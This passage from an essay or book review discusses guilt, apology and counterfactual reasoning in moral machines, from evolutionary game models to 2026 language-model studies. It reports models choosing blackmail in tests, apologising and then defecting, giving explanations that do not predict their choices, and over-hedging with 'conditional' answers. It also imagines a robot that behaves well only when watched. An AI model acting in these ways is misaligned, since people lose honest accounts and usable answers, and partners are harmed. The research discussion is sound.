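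A higher threshold for guilt delays cooperation. With a threshold of 5, a reformer defects six times before it reforms, and the upper limit on γ falls from 9 to 4. Pereira and colleagues found that reformers could still prevail if the threshold was not too high.

### What the guilt does in the model

Lopes and Pereira cite this model in Chapter 12 right after defining guilt by an imagined alternative, and they say that it demonstrated the advantages of "this guilt model". But the agents in it count their own defections and, in the social version, check what the partner did and whether it showed guilt. They do not imagine alternatives, so the model provides no evidence that counterfactual reasoning is necessary for guilt, or even that it helps. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual thinking about guilt could help an agent prevent future guilt,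 but the later model does not include this.

The penalty that guilt imposes also works differently in the model than in Trivers's account, where people cooperate because guilt hurts. The reformer changes its behaviour because its strategy specifies the change, while the repeat offender takes the same penalty every round without changing. The penalty is useful because it lowers the payoff from false remorse. No agent refrains from a first offence because it expects to feel guilty, so the model does not test the preventive guilt that Lopes and Pereira value.

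The reformers have something closer to a means of recognising each other. Two reformers begin by defecting, show guilt and then cooperate. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, compare the guilt-prone strategy in their own model to a "secret handshake", a private signal by which cooperators identify one another. In the 2017 model, each reformer feels guilty about the opening defection only if the other shows guilt. It would be just as consistent for neither to feel guilty, but the equations assume that both do.

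This dependence on the partner fits awkwardly with the distinction between guilt and shame. Lopes and Pereira call guilt an internal, private phenomenon, but the kind that succeeds in the model has to be visible to others and disappears when the partner feels no guilt. Pereira and colleagues defend this dependence as common sense, since there is little reason to feel guilty about harming someone who is trying to harm you, as in war. That argument is reasonable when the partner is an aggressor, but less convincing when the partner has merely failed to show remorse, because most people would still think it wrong to cheat someone who had stopped cheating but never repented.

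### Guilt among neighbours

In the 2017 model, any agent could meet any other and could check whether a partner felt guilty without losing any payoff. Cimpeanu and colleagues changed both assumptions. They put social and non-social guilt into the same population and deducted payoff from agents with social guilt for observing their partners or signalling to them. They also compared three population structures: one where everyone interacts with everyone else, a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and a "scale-free" network of 1,000 agents, where a few agents have very many connections and most have few.

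Where everyone interacted, non-social guilt failed again, and social guilt succeeded only if observing and signalling it reduced payoffs very little. The strategies tend to replace one another in a cycle. Reformers with non-social guilt outperform those with social guilt because they lose no payoff to observing others. Guiltless defectors then exploit the non-social reformers, and reformers with social guilt can displace the defectors. Social guilt keeps its advantage over guiltless defection, by Cimpeanu and colleagues' formula, only if the extra loss of payoff is below about 0.72 in a ten-round game with the same payoffs as before and γ at 1.1.

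Guilt did better on networks. On the grid, when the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost and observing others cost little or nothing, reformers with social guilt dominated over a wide range of γ, from about 1 to 8. Non-social guilt also survived in places, because clusters of cooperative neighbours partly protected it from defectors. It did best on the scale-free network, where it became fairly common when the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost. Total cooperation was then also higher than on the grid.

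Cooperation on the grid did not always need guilt. When cooperation produced four times what the cooperator gave up, guiltless cooperators dominated over a wide range of settings. Agents interacted only with their neighbours, so cooperators could cluster together and benefit from each other.

### Must machines feel guilt?

Lopes and Pereira draw a much stronger conclusion in Chapter 12. They write that the spread of guilt through a population proves that "machines must feel guilt" and that engineers must program them to be capable of it. They do not mention that non-social guilt died out in the same study. Their definition of guilt includes part of the social condition, betraying a partner who has cooperated, but leaves out what an agent should do when both have defected.

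Even social guilt is only one way to sustain cooperation. Rosenstock and O'Connor say that nothing in such models suggests guilt is necessary. They compare it to the giraffe's long neck, which evolved because it helped giraffes reach trees, though giraffes did not have to evolve long necks to eat. In their own model, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for ever, can persist without guilt, although a single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation. Rosenstock and O'Connor can set aside such alternatives because they want to explain an emotion that humans already have, but an engineer choosing how to build a machine has to consider them.

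The simulations show which strategies spread when agents copy successful ones, but engineers can choose a machine's strategy directly. A company that controlled every machine in a warehouse could program them all to cooperate, and guilt would only be a burden. The case for guilt is stronger where machines from different manufacturers must deal with each other and some may cheat, which is the setting Lopes and Pereira have in mind in Chapter 12. Even there, the models support only a rule for responding to defection, which need not be called guilt.

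### Guilt without feeling

In Chapter 11, Lopes and Pereira defend artificial emotions on functionalist grounds. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, so a machine could have the same state as a person if something in it played the same part. They draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that emotional memories guide people's quick decisions, as when someone backs away from a threatening group before working out why. Lopes and Pereira argue that if emotions prepare responses to what may happen next, a machine without hormones could do the same by working out its possible responses in advance.

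Lopes and Pereira don't expect such machines to have emotions like ours. Their example is Gasparzinho, a robot that keeps children company on a cancer ward in Lisbon. It needs some ability to recognise the children's emotions, but they say it obviously has no emotions like those of human beings. They also predict that we will not meet unhappy cars or sad social robots in the near future. If there will be no sad machines, there seems to be little reason to expect guilty ones, so "must feel guilt" in the next chapter is best read as "must have functional guilt".

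The obvious objection is that guilt has to hurt. A person who paid a fine after every offence without minding would seem to lack it. Guilt also involves a belief. Cimpeanu and colleagues write that it requires people to believe they deserve punishment, and an agent that subtracts 1.1 from its score need not believe anything. Lopes and Pereira reply in advance that emotions are not "qualia", the philosophers' term for subjective experiences such as what it is like to see yellow. They regard emotions as patterns of behaviour and bodily states that a computer could reproduce. This assumes what the objector denies, which is that guilt can exist without the unpleasant experience.

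In Chapter 11, Lopes and Pereira also concede, against their own position, that although people can simulate any emotion, as actors do, the result is never the same as in an authentic situation. They write that having courage is very different from simulating it, even in its practical results. A functionalist can accept this by saying that the actor's courage fills only a small part of real courage's role and would fail in real danger. But then functional guilt must fill the whole role of real guilt. It should hold the agent back when betrayal is tempting and nobody is watching, and change what the agent does next.

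The 2017 model falls short of this standard because the deduction for guilt does not cause the reform that follows it. An agent that learned from its deductions to betray its partners less often would more plausibly have functional guilt. If it also calculated the deduction from what its partner would have gained had the agent cooperated, it would match the definition in Chapter 12.

A partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains just as much from a machine that cooperates without feeling anything. The missing feeling matters more when someone wants to hold the machine itself accountable, because blame is usually meant to make a wrongdoer feel guilty. In Chapter 10, Lopes and Pereira point out that we hold companies and states accountable although they have no biological bodies. But unlike a machine acting alone, companies and states contain people who can feel guilty on their behalf.

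## Would such machines be more trustworthy?

Accountability matters to Lopes and Pereira because companies and public bodies already use software in decisions about job applications, medical treatment and court cases. In Chapter 10, *About the End of the World, at Least as We Know It*, they complain that the statistical systems of the time could not justify these decisions to the people affected. They regard explaining, justifying and blaming as "essential conditions for morality", and thought these systems could do none of them.

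Counterfactual reasoning could help, because a justification usually compares the choice with an alternative. Suppose a hiring program tells a rejected applicant that two more years of experience would have earned an interview. The applicant can check the reason against who did get interviews and complain if it is false. White takes the book to also require that a moral machine respond to the reasons other people give it.

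### Why not program the majority's answer?

In Chapter 17, Lopes and Pereira reject building moral machines the easier way, by finding out how most people would resolve each dilemma and programming in that answer. Most people can be wrong, and a machine that copied them would keep repeating their mistake. In a society where most people approved of slavery, for instance, it would return runaway slaves to their owners. They don't trust a single moral theory either, and prefer a selected combination. They warn that utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good they produce, could have monstrous results if used alone.

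Pereira still gives some weight to majorities, since he and Saptawijaya cited a survey when they turned to the doctrine of triple effect for the Loop case. A survey can be a good reason to re-examine a principle, even though it doesn't settle whether the principle is right. But somebody has to decide when the majority is mistaken, and Lopes and Pereira admit in Chapter 10 that nobody yet knows enough about morality to give machines justifiable rules. For now, they would start with clear norms for particular places, such as hospitals and libraries.

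### The robot and the princess

Chapter 16 describes a computer game that combines imagined options with moral rules. A robot has to rescue a princess from a castle on the far side of a river. A giant spider guards one bridge and a ninja guards the other. The robot imagines the possible crossings, works out that it is more likely to survive a fight with the ninja, and kills him. The princess then refuses to be saved by something that kills humans. On its next attempt, the robot has a new rule against killing humans, which overrides its earlier ones, so it has to take the spider's bridge.

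The robot can imagine crossing either of two bridges, and its rules determine which it prefers. If it could not imagine the second crossing, the new rule would leave it stuck on the riverbank. Without the new rule, it would keep killing the ninja, because its calculation about survival was correct. Anyone who reads the rules can see why the robot changed its behaviour.

The robot only compares possible futures. It does not look back and realise that it should have spared the ninja. The princess makes that judgement, after the ninja is dead. If she had not cared about him, the robot would have had no reason to change. The game therefore shows how a machine can take correction, which is a good reason to trust it more, but that trust also depends on who corrects it.

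### What an apology has to cost

Lopes and Pereira expect robots from different manufacturers to work together where people cannot step in, such as on Mars or deep under water. These robots may not share software, and their makers may be rivals. Even a team of security robots in a shopping centre could include one that criminals had sent to kidnap rich customers. Lopes and Pereira therefore want machines that can detect cheats. They also want machines to admit fault, because they think a cheat that feels guilty, shows remorse and apologises can restore confidence. The apology must be sincere, which for them means that the machine must lose something by apologising.

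Chapter 16 does not specify how high the cost should be, and White, a sympathetic reviewer, was surprised by how little the book says about the programs behind it. The figures come from *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015), by Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues including Pereira and Tom Lenaerts. They modelled 100 players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. Before the game, a player can pay 0.25 to arrange an agreement that both will cooperate in every round. A player who defects ends the agreement and pays the partner 4 in compensation. Players do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time in one setting and 10% in another.

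Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and, if an agreement broke down, took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game. Agreements backed by revenge increased cooperation overall, but a single mistake could end a good partnership. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues therefore let a player who had defected apologise by paying the partner, after which the agreement continued.

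A small payment invites abuse. Consider a faker who joins an agreement, defects in every round and apologises each time. Leaving out mistakes and the fee for arranging the agreement, the payoffs per round are:

| Payment with each apology | Faker | Faker's honest partner | Each of two honest players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the payment is 0.5, apologising costs less than cooperating, so the faker does better than an honest player. In the simulations, fakers took over whenever the payment was too far below the cost of cooperating, and cooperation fell below its level with revenge alone. Some fakers avoid the fee by waiting for others to propose the agreement. The payment has to be above about 1.19 to beat them.

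The payment can also be too high, because honest players sometimes defect by mistake and then have to apologise. Apologisers did best when the payment was between 1, the cost of cooperating, and 4, the compensation for breaking the agreement. When players made mistakes 10% of the time, apologisers stayed ahead until the payment reached about 7, when revenge became the better strategy again.

In this model, apologies show sincerity because they require a sacrifice. A player who means to cooperate can bear that sacrifice after an occasional mistake, but a player who means to cheat can't bear it every round. Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that apologies can also work without a sacrifice if nobody can fake them. Such apologies might suit robots like the princess's rescuer, since an inspector could read their rules and see what they would do next.

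### Language models and what might have been

Large language models, which generate text, have changed the debate since 2020. Like the systems Lopes and Pereira criticised, they learn from data, in this case enormous amounts of text, but they also give reasons for their answers and discuss alternatives when asked.

Language models are only moderately good at long chains of counterfactual reasoning. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six leading models 220 open-ended questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal links, checked whether the answer supported them, and scored the answer against criteria for that question. Scores ranged from 52.0 to 64.6 out of 100, with GPT-5.5 the highest. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human scores, but they measured whether an answer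 was coherent and complete, not whether it was true.

The most common fault in answers that scored below 60 was a missing or unsupported causal step, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Some answers also strayed from the premise and continued as if the change had never happened. Pereira and Saptawijaya's logic programs avoid that mistake by first deleting the rule that conflicts with the premise. But they can use only the causes that a programmer has written in, while a language model can use what it has learned about smartphones.

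Results from shorter tests are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a range of GPT models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 50% on CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions. Guessing would score the same. But a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 79%, probably by picking up patterns in the questions without reasoning about causes. This makes the test a poor measure of counterfactual reasoning.

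*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports another test, in which models judged whether each of 100 counterfactual claims was valid, invalid or conditional on further facts. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. That much caution would be a problem in a machine that had to answer for its conduct, because someone who asks whether a patient would have lived with a different drug needs a better answer than "it depends" when the facts allow one.

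### Do the reasons predict the behaviour?

A machine's explanation deserves trust only if the stated reason actually influenced the decision. One way to check is to change the circumstances and see whether the decision changes as it should if the explanation is true. This test also uses counterfactual reasoning, but the person checking the machine does the reasoning.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 18 models. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to perfect prediction the explanation closed. If it raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, it closed a fifth of the gap.

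Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, depending on the model. A model's own explanation was slightly more useful than one written by an outside model that had given the same answer, so the explanations contain information about how models decide. But they were least useful on moral questions, and closed only 6% of the gap on average for dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

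One of these dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted the wrong action. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

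Models can get better at predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

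Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a particular edit would have changed their own behaviour. The training also helped with new cases, including prompts from a different source. This task is closer to what Lopes and Pereira want than a question about smartphones, because it concerns how the model would have acted if something had been different. But it does not require a judgement about whether acting differently would have been better. Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour had weaker and more mixed results.

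The researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI predict the effect of an edit. This weakens the case for an apology that nobody can fake, at least for language models, because an inspector cannot read their intentions from a list of rules.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has found indirect evidence that learning reasons works better than copying answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models by giving them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant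 advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well.

These results support Lopes and Pereira's suspicion of machines that only copy the right answers. But Claude learned the reasons from examples too, so a machine can learn to give reasons by learning from data, though Chapter 10 suggests the two are opposites. The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles. They did not test counterfactual thinking.

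### Apologising for advantage

The main objection to Lopes and Pereira's hope is that a machine able to imagine alternatives and apologise may do both strategically. Counterfactual reasoning is as useful for bad ends as for good ones, and such a machine could work out which betrayals its partner would forgive and how small an apology the partner would accept.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do after apologising. The group included Han, who worked on the 2015 model. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had gone, let each apologise and give a reason, showed each the other's message, and asked both for their next move. Some apologies were not followed by cooperation. In one condition, Mistral Large 3 apologised in all 30 trials in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected. The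 partner apologised too, and both defected in the next round every time.

In a second experiment, a model could add compensation by taking on some of its partner's penalty points. These are the results after a model had betrayed a cooperating partner, in 30 trials for each model:

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average payment | Apologiser cooperated next | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
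| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Claude and its partner were more likely to cooperate when Claude had apologised without paying, in 9 of 16 trials. Yet in two of the three versions of the game, Claude's average payment was higher than the 2 points a player saved by betraying a cooperator. The reasoning behind the 2015 model implies that apologies with payments that large should have come mainly from players who meant to cooperate.

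The experiment does not refute that model, because each trial ended after the next move and the compensation did not count towards any later score. In the 2015 simulations, by contrast, players who wasted their payoffs lost ground to more successful ones. The broken promises were also not necessarily deliberate deception. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. A cost makes an apology more believable only if the machine, or whoever controls it, understands the cost and has a reason to avoid it.

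Lopes and Pereira give three answers to the objection: apologies should be costly, machines should learn to recognise hypocrisy, and legally binding international norms should govern machines, with international bodies to monitor compliance. None of these measures requires a machine to have good motives. They aim to make cheating unprofitable, so that a strategic machine would cooperate for its own benefit. That may be enough for robots that deal with each other often and can see what their partners do. In the 2015 model, a player always knows when its partner has defected. But the kidnappers' robot in the shopping centre would behave perfectly until it was alone with a customer, when nobody else could see what it did.

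The norms would also have to create the agreements that make apology useful. Pereira and colleagues reported in 2021 that players who have made no commitments to each other rarely apologize. White points to a result in Chapter 17 that raising the compensation for a broken agreement stops helping once it roughly equals the cost of the agreement plus the benefit of cooperation, or about 2.25 with the 2015 figures. Beyond that, regulators would probably do better to catch more breaches than to raise the fines.

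Pereira and colleagues say that the offending agent should bear the cost personally, but a robot normally owns nothing, so its owner or manufacturer would have to pay. This fits the advice of João Caraça, who wrote one of the book's prefaces. White reports that he thinks people should worry more about the creators of machines than about the machines. If owners and manufacturers have to pay, the norms must also bind powerful companies and states. Lopes and Pereira doubt that this will happen where the danger is greatest. They think it would be wise to ban autonomous weapons, but those who could impose a ban are promoting the weapons.
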